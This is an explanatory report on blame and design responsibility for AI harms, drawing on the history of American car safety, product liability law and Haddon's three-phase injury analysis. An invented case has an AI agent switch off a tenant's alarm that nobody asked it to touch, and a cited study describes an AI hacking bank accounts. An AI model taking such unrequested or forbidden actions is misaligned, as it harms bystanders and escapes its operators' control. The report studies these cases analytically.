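# Design responsibility and user blame for AI harms: what the history of car safety shows

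## What does it mean to blame a user or a design?

Design responsibility is the principle that the maker of a product should answer for harm that its design caused or made worse, even when a careless user triggered it. The principle took hold in car safety between the 1940s and the 1960s. Most people had blamed road deaths on bad drivers for decades, but researchers, lawmakers and courts came to accept that a car must also protect people when its driver makes a mistake. People are now having a similar argument about artificial intelligence (AI), because chatbots and other AI systems contribute to harms that a user's carelessness, distress or malice also helped cause.

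### Two invented cases

A driver reading a message on her phone hits a pedestrian on a crossing at about 15 miles an hour. The manufacturer has fixed a pointed steel ornament to the front of the bonnet. At that speed, a plain bonnet would have bruised his hip. The ornament opens an artery in his thigh, and he spends a month in hospital.

A property company runs its blocks of flats with an AI agent, an AI system that acts with little supervision. The caretaker of one block wants it to shut off the heating in flat 12, which is empty, but types 21. The instructions tell him to read the confirmation screen, but he taps through it. An elderly woman lives in flat 21. Her low-temperature alarm should bring someone to the door after about an hour of cold, but when the agent shuts off the heating, it also switches off the alarm, which nobody asked it to do. She lies in the cold until morning and goes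 to hospital with hypothermia.

In both cases, a careless user started the trouble, and the product turned a small harm to a bystander into a serious one.

### Four questions in one

The question "who is responsible?" can mean who caused the harm, who deserves moral blame for it, who must pay, or who is best placed to prevent the next case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts them to AI as causal, moral, legal and role responsibility. Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position.

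Porter and colleagues require only that an actor be *a* cause of the outcome, meaning a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were enough to produce it. The driver's glance at her phone and the ornament both qualify, because without the glance there would have been no collision, and without the ornament the same collision would have left only a bruise. Finding that the driver caused the crash therefore does not weaken the finding that the design caused the wound. Likewise, finding that the caretaker's slip was a cause does not weaken the finding that the agent's power over the alarm was one too.

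Moral blame requires more than causing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a man who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion but may not deserve blame for it. Porter and colleagues ask whether the actor could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of the care owed to other people. The driver meets all three conditions for blame. Whether the car company does too depends on facts the story leaves out. If its engineers had read reports of such wounds and kept the ornament for its looks, the company may deserve more blame than a driver who looked down for two seconds. On Porter and colleagues' account, the AI agent deserves no blame because it cannot choose to act differently.

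Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's my role* that a party can be liable without being at fault, and sometimes without having contributed to the harm at all. An employer, for example, commonly has to pay for an employee's negligence, so the property company may owe the tenant money for the caretaker's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong.

Prevention is about avoiding future injuries. The driver could have spared the man entirely by putting her phone away, whereas a flat badge would still have left him bruised. But the manufacturer can change every new car at once, and the change works even when drivers are careless. Which remedy does more good depends on how far people change their habits and what the redesign costs, not on who behaved worst. Porter and colleagues add that whoever holds a duty should be able to fulfil it. They give the example of a driver who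 is expected to take over from an automated vehicle instantly, which is not achievable.

Some philosophers have tried to merge blame with prevention. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask where punishment or reward would be effective. A strong criticism of such views, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that they can justify treating someone as blameworthy even when everyone knows that person is innocent. That is a good reason to keep the question of who is to blame separate from the question of how to prevent harm. A regulator can require a company to remove a hazard without blaming anyone.

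People can blame both the user and the AI system for the same harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, and a system that did so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the system an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. In a second experiment, where the user had ordered the hacking, the user averaged 87 and the system 47. When the researchers added the developer to the story, participants rated the user as less of a cause, but their rating of the AI did not fall.

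The scores in each pair add up to more than 100 because participants rated each party separately. A person can think worse of the company without thinking better of the user. But a jury that divides damages has to make the shares total 100, and it can't give any to the AI system, which is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and split the fault for AI-related accidents among victim, deployer, user and AI system. About 36% of them put some of it on the system. After learning that this was not allowed, they shifted blame to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on how the researchers counted. That range is too wide to establish the size of the effect, and online volunteers reading a paragraph are not a real jury. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that blame aimed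 at a machine will end up with the company behind it.

### Developer, deployer, user

The heating case involves one more company than the car crash. A *developer* builds and trains an AI system. A *deployer*, here the property company, is an organisation that uses the system in its own product or operations. The *user*, here the caretaker, is the person who operates it, as a driver operates a car. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

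Legal definitions differ a little. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, calls the developer a "provider" and also uses the word for a firm that commissions a system and sells it under its own name. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone chatting with a bot at home is not a deployer.

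How a developer and deployer should share a loss is partly a matter for their contract, and Nguyen and colleagues don't take the question further. In discrimination claims over automated decisions, a new Colorado law divides fault between developer and deployer in proportion to what each did. The law was signed in May 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). According to a summary on Mondaq, it also voids contract terms that would protect either from liability for its own part in the discrimination.

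### Misuse and failure

*Misuse* is use of an AI system against the developer's rules or intentions. It can be malicious, as when a fraudster clones a voice, desperate, as when a person in crisis gets around a chatbot's safeguards, or careless, as when the caretaker tapped through a screen he was supposed to read. *Failure* is harmful behaviour by the system that its user neither asked for nor wanted. The heating case involved both, because the caretaker misused the agent and the agent failed when it switched off the alarm.

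Researchers often separate misuse from failure by intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), reserves "misuse" for cases where a user deliberately has the system cause harm. It divides what this report calls failure into misalignment, where the system knowingly goes against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where the system causes harm without "knowing" that it will. The paper uses these groups, which it accepts overlap, to choose countermeasures for catastrophic risks, where the presence of an adversary matters a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly has separate chapters on malicious use and malfunctions. The caretaker's slip fits poorly under either heading, since he meant no harm and the heating went off exactly where he had typed. But the history of car safety is mostly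 about careless users like him, so misuse has to include them in this report.

### The legal vocabulary

American courts decide who must pay with the help of six ideas.

| Idea | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Harm through a lack of reasonable care | The driver reads her phone instead of watching the road |
| Strict liability | A seller pays for harm from a defective product, however careful it was | A brake hose from a bad batch splits, although the factory checked its hoses properly |
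| Design defect | The plan of the product is unreasonably dangerous, so every unit has the fault | Every car of the model carries the steel ornament |
| Failure to warn | The maker does not tell people about a foreseeable danger that is not obvious | The developer never mentions that the agent can silence alarms |
| Foreseeable misuse | Misuse that a careful maker could expect, even though it forbids it | Caretakers tap through confirmation screens |
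| Comparative fault | Damages follow each party's percentage of blame | A pedestrian who is 10% to blame recovers $90,000 of a $100,000 loss |

Under the Massachusetts model jury instructions, *Products Liability Claims* (2025), an injured person bringing a design claim must show that a feasible alternative design would have reduced the risk without costing too much or impairing the product's performance. Jurors weigh how severe and how likely the harm was, what a safer design would have cost, and what the warnings said. A warning does not excuse a manufacturer that could have prevented serious harm with a slight design change. The fact that the whole industry did the same thing is not decisive either. A manufacturer is also liable for negligent design that worsens injuries in a foreseeable accident, a duty that courts developed in car-crash cases.

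CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a chapter of a torts textbook, uses a Nevada case to describe another test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user with ordinary knowledge would expect. A steel spike on a bonnet might pass this test because anyone can see it, even though it would fail a comparison with a flat badge. Ordinary users may have no settled expectation about what an AI agent can switch off.

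*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that courts have moved from strict liability back towards negligence in cases about design and warnings, where the injured person has to point to a reasonable alternative or a missing warning. Courts still impose liability without proof of fault for manufacturing defects, where a unit departs from its intended design. Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so its faults will tend to look like design defects, and the victim will have to show what the developer should have done instead. It is also unclear how far product liability rules apply to AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that they apply cleanly when an AI system works as a bounded instrument and the harm comes from a defect in it, rather than from its authority to plan on its own.

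Misuse seldom frees a manufacturer of all responsibility. Massachusetts judges tell jurors that a manufacturer is responsible for any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires a manufacturer that blames a third party's later misconduct to show, among other things, that a reasonable person would find the conduct "highly unusual or an extraordinary response". Looking at a phone while driving does not meet that test. The council's notes to *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* treat misuse as a complete defence only if it was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the harm. Otherwise, jurors consider it when they assign each party a percentage of responsibility.

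Colorado's new law, by contrast, does not hold a developer liable in the discrimination claims it covers if the deployer used the system for something other than its intended purpose, even if that use was foreseeable. The difference between intended and foreseeable use is large, because a developer can write its own list of intended uses but cannot control which uses are foreseeable.

Blaming the user does clear the maker in one respect. In Massachusetts, people who knew a product was defective and dangerous, and unreasonably used it anyway, cannot recover for their own injuries on a claim for breach of warranty, the state's form of strict liability. The pedestrian and the tenant were not users, and bystanders can generally sue too. Notes from the Colorado Judicial Branch, for example, describe a maker as liable to anyone it may reasonably expect the product to affect.

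Suppose a jury in the car case puts 60% of the fault for the man's $100,000 loss on the driver and 40% on the manufacturer. If each pays only its own share, the driver owes $60,000 and the manufacturer $40,000. Under a rule called joint and several liability, which some states limit to defendants with most of the fault, the man can collect the full amount from the manufacturer. If the driver has no money, the man would be left $60,000 short without this rule.

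These two cases are alike because they were constructed to be. A real AI system may differ importantly from a car in what it can do without being asked, how quickly its maker can change it, and how well anyone can predict its use. Whether the shift from blaming drivers to redesigning cars holds a lesson for AI therefore needs testing, and writers who have compared the two have drawn opposite lessons.

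## Why were drivers blamed for road deaths, and what changed that?

When cars became common in American cities in the 1910s, most people blamed road deaths on the car and its driver. Children played in the street, adults crossed wherever they liked, and a driver who went faster than a horse was held responsible for any harm that resulted. The historian Peter Norton (2007) estimates in *Street Rivals* that traffic killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

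Judges and juries mostly took the pedestrian's side. In 1913 a Chicago judge ruled that the streets belonged to the city and not to "the automobilists", and ten years later a safety expert complained that juries made the car owner pay no matter who was at fault. City speed limits were low, with a median of ten miles an hour in 1906. During "safety weeks", when cities put on parades and displays about accidents, floats showed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to children who had died in the street.

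Some people wanted to change the car itself by limiting its speed. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring cars to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Local car businesses paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. In a later article, *Four Paradigms* (2015), Norton warns against assuming that Americans of the 1920s tolerated road deaths just because they responded differently from later reformers.

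### How pedestrians became jaywalkers

Norton argues that car makers, dealers and motor clubs learned from the Cincinnati vote that they had to fight for the idea that streets were for vehicles. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had already warned colleagues in 1920 that bad publicity would bring "almost unbearable restrictions" unless city people came to accept this idea. Laws alone were not enough to persuade them. When police in Kansas City tried to keep pedestrians out of the roadway, some women hit the officers with parasols.

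Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was someone too backward to know how to walk in a city. In Syracuse in 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus shouted the word at careless pedestrians through a megaphone. Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids handed out cards in 1921 telling people they were jaywalking. At a New York safety parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown while the crowd laughed. Norton compares these campaigns to earlier ones in factories. After new laws made employers pay for workplace accidents, safety posters about a fool named Otto Nobetter put some of the responsibility back on workers.

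A Los Angeles traffic code that took effect in January 1925 required downtown pedestrians to use crosswalks and obey signals. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while the club publicised the rules. At first, police blew whistles at offenders to make passers-by stare, instead of fining them. The code became a model for other cities.

The industry also tried to influence newspaper coverage. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major car maker except Ford, gave papers blank accident forms, collected the completed ones and sent back its own statistics on who was to blame. George Graham, the manufacturer who proposed the scheme, announced before the first forms came back that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. By November 1924, a New York traffic magistrate, Bruce Cobb, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalking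 for 70% to 90% of accidents. In five large newspapers, Norton found 124 uses of the word in 1924 alone, compared with 119 articles in all the years up to 1922. The idea spread quickly, but these counts don't show how much the industry contributed. Nobody had managed to slow cars down, and police and safety campaigners had their own reasons to want pedestrians out of the way.

Motor clubs criticized some drivers too. In 1922 the American Automobile Association offered $25 for the best new insult for reckless motorists and chose "flivverboob". Blaming reckless drivers, like blaming foolish pedestrians, ignored the car's role. The historian Amy Gangloff said on 99% Invisible's *The Nut Behind the Wheel* that in the first half of the twentieth century the idea that a car's design might affect your chance of surviving a crash "wasn't even on the radar".

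### Three Es and a nut

Safety work soon had a slogan, the "three Es" of engineering, education and enforcement. The CDC, the US public health agency, credits it to Julian Harvey in 1923. It became the basis of what officials called a "balanced" programme after Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, held national conferences in 1924 and 1926. The National Safety Council, a private body founded in 1913, promoted it to the public through posters, broadcasts and local branches. In 1946, a conference under President Truman adopted an "Action Program" along the same lines.

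Ralph Nader, a lawyer and the car industry's best-known critic, later complained that "education" and "enforcement" had focused on the motorist and "engineering" on the highway. This was a little unfair. The Council replied that the 1924 conference had made 26 recommendations for safer vehicles, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), the last chapter of its history of road safety policy. But nobody had to follow them. Even in the 1950s, Weingroff notes in *A Moment in Time*, the federal government had no authority to require safer designs.

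The evidence for the three Es was uneven. An earlier chapter of the same history, the Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 4* (2024), summarises a report that the Bureau of Public Roads sent to Congress in 1959. The evidence for road engineering was good. Accident and death rates on highways that traffic could enter and leave only at set points were a third to a half of those on ordinary roads. On education, the Bureau found the research on driver training too poorly designed to show whether it worked, and doubted that advertising could reach drivers, since nearly all of them thought they were better than average. On enforcement, taking licences from repeat offenders seemed to reduce accidents, but the standard driving test had little relation to safety.

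The joke that the most dangerous part of a car was "the nut behind the wheel" dates from the same years as the slogan. Popik's *The most dangerous part of an automobile* traces a version to a Brooklyn newspaper of December 1922. Most accounts of road accidents in the 1950s held drivers responsible for nine out of ten. According to Time's *WHY CARS MUST-AND CAN-BE MADE SAFER*, car companies liked to cite a National Safety Council estimate that careless driving caused 85% of accidents.

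Those figures depended on how people investigated accidents. Police recorded traffic violations and courts wanted to know who was legally at fault, so both looked for something a driver had done wrong and usually stopped once they found it. An officer could correctly record that a driver had run a red light and leave no record of what had crushed her chest. According to the Bureau's 1959 report, the vehicle seemed to matter so rarely partly because a crash often destroyed the evidence or left it out of reach. The Council's national statistics did not distinguish between makes or models, and Nader accused insurers of withholding what they knew about dangerous designs.

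### Accident-prone drivers

Most motorists considered themselves good drivers, which made it easy to believe that a small, dangerous minority caused most accidents. If so, the authorities could make the roads safe by finding these "accident-prone" people and taking away their licences. The 1959 report cited research that relied on ratings from supervisors and credit agencies, and described people with repeated accidents as often "social delinquents or irresponsibles".

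Chance alone produces repeaters, which is a problem for the theory. If 100,000 equally careful drivers each have, on average, one accident every ten years, entirely at random, about 470 of them will have two or more in any one year. Those 470, fewer than one in 200, will account for nearly 10% of that year's accidents and will look dangerous. Yet banning them all would cut the next year's accidents by only about 0.5%, because they were unlucky, not unusually bad drivers.

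In 1965, the Bureau of Public Roads checked accident records and found that almost entirely different people had accidents from one year to the next. John Connor, the Secretary of Commerce, concluded that taking repeat-accident drivers off the road would have "virtually no effect" on the following year's accident total. Most accidents happened to ordinary, responsible drivers. Some drivers were riskier than others, but screening tests were so inaccurate that catching even a few of them meant rejecting many safe drivers.

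Bad driving still contributed to road deaths. According to the Bureau's figures, alcohol appeared in 25% to 35% of cases in many sets of accident reports and was a factor in up to half of fatal accidents. A national register, meant to stop drivers who had lost their licence in one state from getting one in another, held about 860,000 names by 1966.

### What a fall can teach about a crash

While safety officials focused on drivers, Hugh De Haven, an inventor without a degree, was asking why some people survived crashes. He had trained as a pilot in the First World War and was the only survivor of a mid-air collision in 1917. According to Ramsey (2015), in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*, he spent the rest of his service collecting the bodies of other casualties, and he kept seeing causes of death that engineers could have removed. Most people at the time thought survival was a matter of luck.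 In 1935, after seeing a car accident that badly injured the driver's face, he began to study the question on his own. He dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet, looked at head injuries in a New York hospital, and collected newspaper reports of people who had survived long falls.

In his 1942 paper, De Haven analysed eight falls from 50 to 150 feet, calculating the forces in each and comparing them with the injuries. An extract from Guru Madhavan's book *Applied Minds* on Scroll.in describes one of his cases, a 27-year-old woman who jumped from a seventh-floor window, crashed through a pine roof and landed on her head at 40 miles an hour. She survived with a cut scalp and a broken bone in her neck, and De Haven was intrigued that the roof was more badly damaged than she was. Weird Universe's *Longest fall without a parachute* describes another case, in which a 42-year-old woman fell 55 feet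 into a garden, hit the soil at 37 miles an hour, made a hollow four inches deep and got up unhurt.

Those four inches matter because a body that slows evenly from speed *v* over a distance *d* has a deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. For the woman in the garden, this comes to about 137 times the force of gravity. If she had hit a surface at the same speed that gave way by only a quarter of an inch, the figure would have been 16 times higher, about 2,200. De Haven concluded that a person can briefly withstand about 200 times the force of gravity if it acts across the body and not along its length. He reasoned that cars and aircraft could therefore protect people by reducing the impact and spreading it over more of the body. In *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*, Nader recalls reading the paper "with fascination" as a law student in the mid-1950s.

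Madhavan notes that some people called De Haven a crackpot, but his eight well-documented survivors were enough to refute a common belief that the human body could not survive a violent crash. He had picked them from newspaper clippings, so they could not show how often people survive such falls, because nobody counted those who died. Estimating how much a padded dashboard would help the average motorist required many more cases.

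Cornell University's medical college set up a Crash Injury Research project in 1942, with De Haven as director, to collect crash injury data. In 1941, New York's chief medical examiner had objected that no two people were alike, so researchers could learn nothing about one person's injuries from another's. To answer this objection, Cornell's investigators recorded every crash and its injuries using the same codes, so that researchers could look for patterns across many accidents. The project began with aircraft and turned to cars in the early 1950s. Its work on padded dashboards, restraints and seats that absorb force gave reformers specific changes to ask for.

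John Paul Stapp, an Air Force colonel, tested on himself how much deceleration a person could withstand. In 1954 he rode a rocket sled that went from 632 miles an hour to a stop in 1.4 seconds, and he had no permanent injury. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* treats this as confirmation of De Haven's work, although the two cases differed. Stapp's average deceleration was about 21 times gravity, far below De Haven's figure, but it lasted much longer, and a harness held him in place. He was also a single volunteer who had prepared for the ride. Still, the harness had kept him from what safety researchers call the *second collision*, when the occupant hits the inside of the car after the car has hit something.

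### From the laboratory to Congress

This research reached a wider public through Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an aide to the governor of New York who had chaired the state's traffic safety committee. In his April 1959 article "Epidemic on the Highways", he compared telling people to drive carefully with fighting typhoid by urging each family to boil its own water. About 80 million people drove cars, too many to control with slogans, while perhaps a dozen people decided how American cars were designed.

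Moynihan also criticized the Council's statistics. The Council took credit when deaths fell, but he thought doctors had probably become better at keeping victims alive. The Council counted 1.4 million road injuries in 1957, while the US Public Health Service put the figure nearer 5 million, perhaps partly because the two organizations defined an injury differently. Moynihan's argument about speed was weaker. He pointed out that two-thirds of road deaths happened at under 50 miles an hour, but this doesn't show whether fast driving is more dangerous unless we also know how much people drove at each speed.

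In 1958 his committee had asked the National Safety Council to rate the safety features of cars. The retired general who ran the council replied that this would be against policy. The committee wrote back that it was suggesting a change of policy, and got no reply.

In Congress, Kenneth Roberts of Alabama had been holding hearings on the same subject. His bill required safety features only in cars that the federal government bought. The House of Representatives passed it in 1959 and 1962, but it did not become law until August 1964, and Roberts lost his seat that November. The first standards under it, issued in June 1965, covered 17 items, including padded dashboards, seat belt anchorages, stronger door latches and impact-absorbing steering wheels. Nader complained that officials had let company engineers comment on drafts until the standards went to the printer, and that the final version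 mostly approved options the companies already sold.

Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened broader hearings in March 1965, and Moynihan, by then at the Department of Labor, testified that month. Nader, who had worked for him there as a consultant at $50 a day, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. Its first chapter was about the Chevrolet Corvair, a small General Motors car whose rear end, he argued, could slide out and cause a rollover. In the rest of the book he attacked the industry, the insurers and the Council, which in his view had taught the public to focus on the driver in order to keep attention off the car.

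When Nader testified in February 1966, he acknowledged that drivers would make mistakes, look out of the window or drive drunk. He told the senators that these drivers and "the innocent people that are coming down the road" needed a second line of defence. He preferred measures that worked without anyone's repeated cooperation. He also argued that engineers could interrupt the events leading to an injury even if no one fully understood why the accident had happened.

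### The industry's case

John Gordon, the president of General Motors, had answered the critics in 1961. He said that giving up on teaching drivers and trying to make collisions harmless was "a perplexing combination of defeatism and wishful thinking". He was right that nobody could make a car crashproof, but De Haven's research required only that some crashes do less damage. He also had a point about prevention, since a padded dashboard doesn't protect pedestrians.

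Manufacturers also said that customers did not want safety. Ford had advertised the safety features of its 1956 cars while Chevrolet advertised power and looks, and Chevrolet sold more. People in the industry said that Ford had sold safety and Chevy had sold cars. Nader replied that Ford had trailed Chevrolet in other years as well, that the 1956 model was barely changed from the year before, and that Ford's own figures showed the safety options selling well. One year's sales cannot show whether customers wanted safety, because the cars differed in too many other ways. Only about 1% of drivers used seat belts at the end of the 1950s, but that may not show indifference, because belts were expensive and hard to fit, and Moynihan reported that dealers discouraged people from buying them.

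Companies also objected to the cost. This was a weak objection to the smallest changes. Health officials wanted every car to have mountings for seat belts, at about 50 cents a car, and manufacturers refused mainly because of the expense. Nader contrasted such savings with the $700 or more that annual styling changes added to the price of a new car, according to a study he cited. But rebuilding a car's structure would have cost far more, and even President Johnson, when he signed the 1966 laws, hoped the industry would add safety "without building on more costs".

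General Motors had a better argument when it called for safer roads. Its engineer Kenneth Stonex had cleared fixed objects from within 100 feet of the pavement at the company's test track and wanted the same done on public roads. The low death rates on limited-access highways supported his view. Nader objected mainly because taxpayers, rather than car companies, would pay for the changes.

The National Safety Council denied that it took orders from the industry. Car companies and related businesses had provided about 14% of what it spent on traffic safety in 1965, and car makers directly employed 13 of its 201 board members. The Council's more substantial criticism of Nader's book was that he had said too little about whether people would wear seat belts, and that many design improvements would not be fully effective without them.

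### General Motors investigates its critic

In early March 1966, newspapers and magazines reported that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. According to the reports, the detectives had questioned his acquaintances about his private life and possible anti-Semitism, and used women to try to compromise him. The company called it a "routine investigation" to find out whether he was working with people suing over the Corvair, and denied harassing him.

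Ribicoff suspected an attempt to intimidate a Senate witness and called the company's president, James Roche, to testify on March 22. Roche said in front of television cameras that he had not known of the investigation at the time, but he took responsibility for it and apologised. He also promised more research on the second collision. Ribicoff told Nader that the detectives had cost $6,700 and found nothing against him. The publicity made *Unsafe at Any Speed* a bestseller.

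### The 1966 Acts

Johnson signed two laws on September 9, 1966. One of them, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, ordered the government to set safety standards for all new cars. The standards had to protect the public from "unreasonable risk" due to a vehicle's design, construction or performance, including the risk of injury once an accident had happened. Manufacturers had to tell buyers about safety defects and could be fined up to $1,000 per violation, capped at $400,000 for a related series of violations.

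The Highway Safety Act dealt with drivers and roads. It required every state to run a safety programme or risk losing federal highway money. These programmes included driver education, licensing, accident records, road design and emergency services. The Act also ordered a study of alcohol. Congress was now trying to make cars safer as well as drivers. Johnson put William Haddon, a doctor who studied accidents as a public health problem, in charge of both the vehicle and highway safety programmes.

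The Act required the first standards by January 31, 1967, and most of them applied to cars built from January 1, 1968. The requirements included seat belts, padded interiors, steering columns that give way under the driver's chest, and brakes with a backup circuit. Many resembled those on the 1965 list for government cars, and the largest change was that they now applied to everyone's cars.

### Science, scandal or rising deaths?

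The number of deaths barely grew for 20 years, then rose sharply in the early 1960s. Norton gave the 1923 figure in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*. The other figures come from the Federal Highway Administration, whose sources differ slightly for some years.

| Year | US road deaths | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 17,000–18,000 | Cincinnati votes on speed governors |
| 1941 | 39,969 | Record that stands until 1962 |
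| 1961 | 38,091 | Gordon's speech against design regulation |
| 1962 | about 41,000 | Deaths per mile begin to rise |
| 1963 | 43,564 | Toll continues to rise |
| 1964 | 47,700 | Roberts's bill becomes law |
| 1965 | over 49,000 | Ribicoff's hearings open; Nader's book appears |
| 1972 | 54,589 | Highest toll on record |

Between 1941 and 1958, Americans doubled the distance they drove without any increase in road deaths, so defenders of the three Es could say that their methods worked. That claim became much harder to defend after 1961. Deaths rose by almost 30% in four years, and deaths per 100 million miles, the Council's preferred measure, rose from 5.2 in 1961 to 5.6 in 1964. In January 1966, two months before the General Motors story broke, Johnson announced that he would propose a safety law.

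The rising death toll helps to explain when Congress acted, but not why it chose to regulate the car, since a frightened public could have demanded more police instead. The death rate had also been slightly higher in 1940, at 26.1 per 100,000 people against 24.9 in 1964, and no such law had followed. De Haven and Cornell made the difference by showing how to make the inside of a car less dangerous, and Moynihan and Nader both drew on their work. But De Haven's paper was 24 years old by the time of the Acts, so the science cannot have been enough on its own.

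The scandal probably decided how strict the law would be. Helen Kahn, who covered Washington for the trade paper *Automotive News*, wrote in September 1966 that the Act was far stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months earlier. The industry first wanted no bill, then accepted one that would have let companies and states set the standards and given the federal government only optional powers. After the headlines about detectives, it asked the House for mandatory standards, though it still wanted the states to have a major role. Kahn thought the House then toughened the bill to avoid looking as if it had sold out. This is one reporter's judgement, but the weak standards of 1965, which the industry had helped to shape with little public attention, suggest what the law might have looked like without the scandal.

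## How does dividing a crash into three phases work?

William Haddon, the doctor whom President Johnson put in charge of the new safety programmes, thought safety officials had paid too much attention to why crashes begin. His method, which is based on an idea from the study of infectious disease, divides a crash into three phases: before, during and after. The aim is to find something in each phase that people could change to reduce injuries.

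### Energy as the injury agent

Swamps and warm weather make malaria more likely, but nobody catches it without the parasite. Epidemiologists, who study how disease spreads through populations, call such a necessary cause the disease's agent. Haddon's *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) describes how researchers found the equivalent for injuries, the *injury agent*.

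In 1949 the epidemiologist John E. Gordon (not the General Motors president of the same name) noticed that injuries, like infections, have seasons, local outbreaks and long-term trends. But he treated things such as a loose board in a house as the equivalent of the germ, and people often get hurt where there is no loose board. In 1961 James Gibson, a psychologist at Cornell, wrote that only "some energy interchange" can injure a living thing. The energy is mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon reached almost the same conclusion three months later. He had attended part of the conference for which Gibson wrote his paper, but says he had neither heard nor read it, and he credits Gibson with stating the idea first.

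Energy injures the body when it arrives faster than the body can withstand. A rocket gives an astronaut a huge amount of energy, but gradually enough to do no harm, whereas a steering column can kill a driver with far less. De Haven's study of falls had already shown that injury depends heavily on the surface a person hits. The limit also varies from person to person, since brittle bones break under forces that healthy ones survive.

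Some injuries don't fit this account neatly. Water drowns people without delivering harmful energy to them, and frostbite comes from too little heat. Haddon expanded the theory to cover drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning by including substances that interfere with the body's own use of energy, and he called missing heat a "negative agent". These additions make the theory less tidy than Gibson's version, but they matter little for car crashes, where mechanical energy does nearly all the damage.

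Haddon described an injury with five terms. The *host* is the person who gets hurt, and the *injury agent* is the energy. A *vehicle* is any object that carries the energy to the host, such as a car, a bullet or a falling branch. A living carrier, such as a biting dog, is a *vector*. The *environment* is everything else, including the road, the weather and the law. Haddon distinguished the carrier from what it carries because many remedies work on the carrier. Health officials can fight malaria, for example, by killing mosquitoes, without attacking the parasites inside patients.

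People find it hard to think of a car crash in phases because the damaging forces usually act for less than a tenth of a second. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers and later led by Haddon, made slow-motion films of crashes. Haddon reports that first-time viewers commonly said they had never before understood what happens in a crash.

### Before, during and after

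Haddon was running the federal programmes when he set out the three phases for road safety in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*.

The *pre-crash phase* covers everything that makes a crash more likely. Haddon's examples include drunk driving, burst tyres and badly designed or badly marked roads. He suspected that faulty cars caused more crashes than official figures showed. As evidence, he pointed out that death rates were lower in states that had introduced vehicle inspections. This is suggestive, but those states may also have differed in their roads, policing or wealth.

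The *crash phase* covers the factors that determine how badly people are hurt once a crash has begun. Doors that burst open, for example, let passengers fall onto the road. Haddon wrote that for 70 years designers had aimed the steering shaft at the driver's chest like a spear. A better steering assembly would bring the driver to a stop gradually. Road design matters too. Some guard rails had pointed ends that pierced cars, and rigid poles stood where engineers could have put ones that break away.

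The *post-crash phase* covers whether people who survive the impact stay alive and how well they recover. Haddon cited a survey of 133 cities and towns in which 38% had no agency in charge of setting up ambulance services. Among respondents, 76% knew of no specific training in removing injured people from wrecked cars. He admitted that nobody knew how many people died because of poor emergency care, but put the number at tens of thousands a year. He gave no data to support this figure, which would be a very large share of the roughly 50,000 annual road deaths if he meant road casualties alone.

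Car companies answered the demand for safer interiors by saying that cars are not meant to crash. Some people argued that crashes were too rare to be worth designing for. Haddon replied with an estimate that he and another doctor, James Goddard, had first worked out in 1961. The National Health Survey found that motor vehicle crashes injured more than four million Americans a year, most of them drivers and passengers. From this, Haddon calculated that at least one car in five would at some time be in a crash that injured someone against its interior, and that about one in thirty would injure or kill a pedestrian.

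The same risk can look different to a car's owner and its manufacturer. If a car lasts ten years and has a one in five chance of injuring someone inside it over that time, the risk is only about 2% a year, so the owner can reasonably think of such a crash as unlikely. But a company that sells a million of these cars should expect 200,000 of them to injure someone inside. It can soften the dashboard without knowing which cars those will be or whose fault the crashes will be.

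The estimate depends on what counts as an injury. Using the National Safety Council's lower count of 1.4 million a year, the same reasoning gives roughly one car in fourteen. Even that rate refutes the claim that injuries inside cars were too rare to plan for, but it doesn't show how many of them a better design would prevent or at what price.

### One crash in twelve cells

The *Haddon matrix* is a table with the three phases down the side and the person, the vehicle and the environment across the top. Haddon often split the environment into physical and social parts, which gives twelve cells. The Iowa Department of Transportation's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes* fills in all twelve for car crashes in general. The table below does the same for one invented crash.

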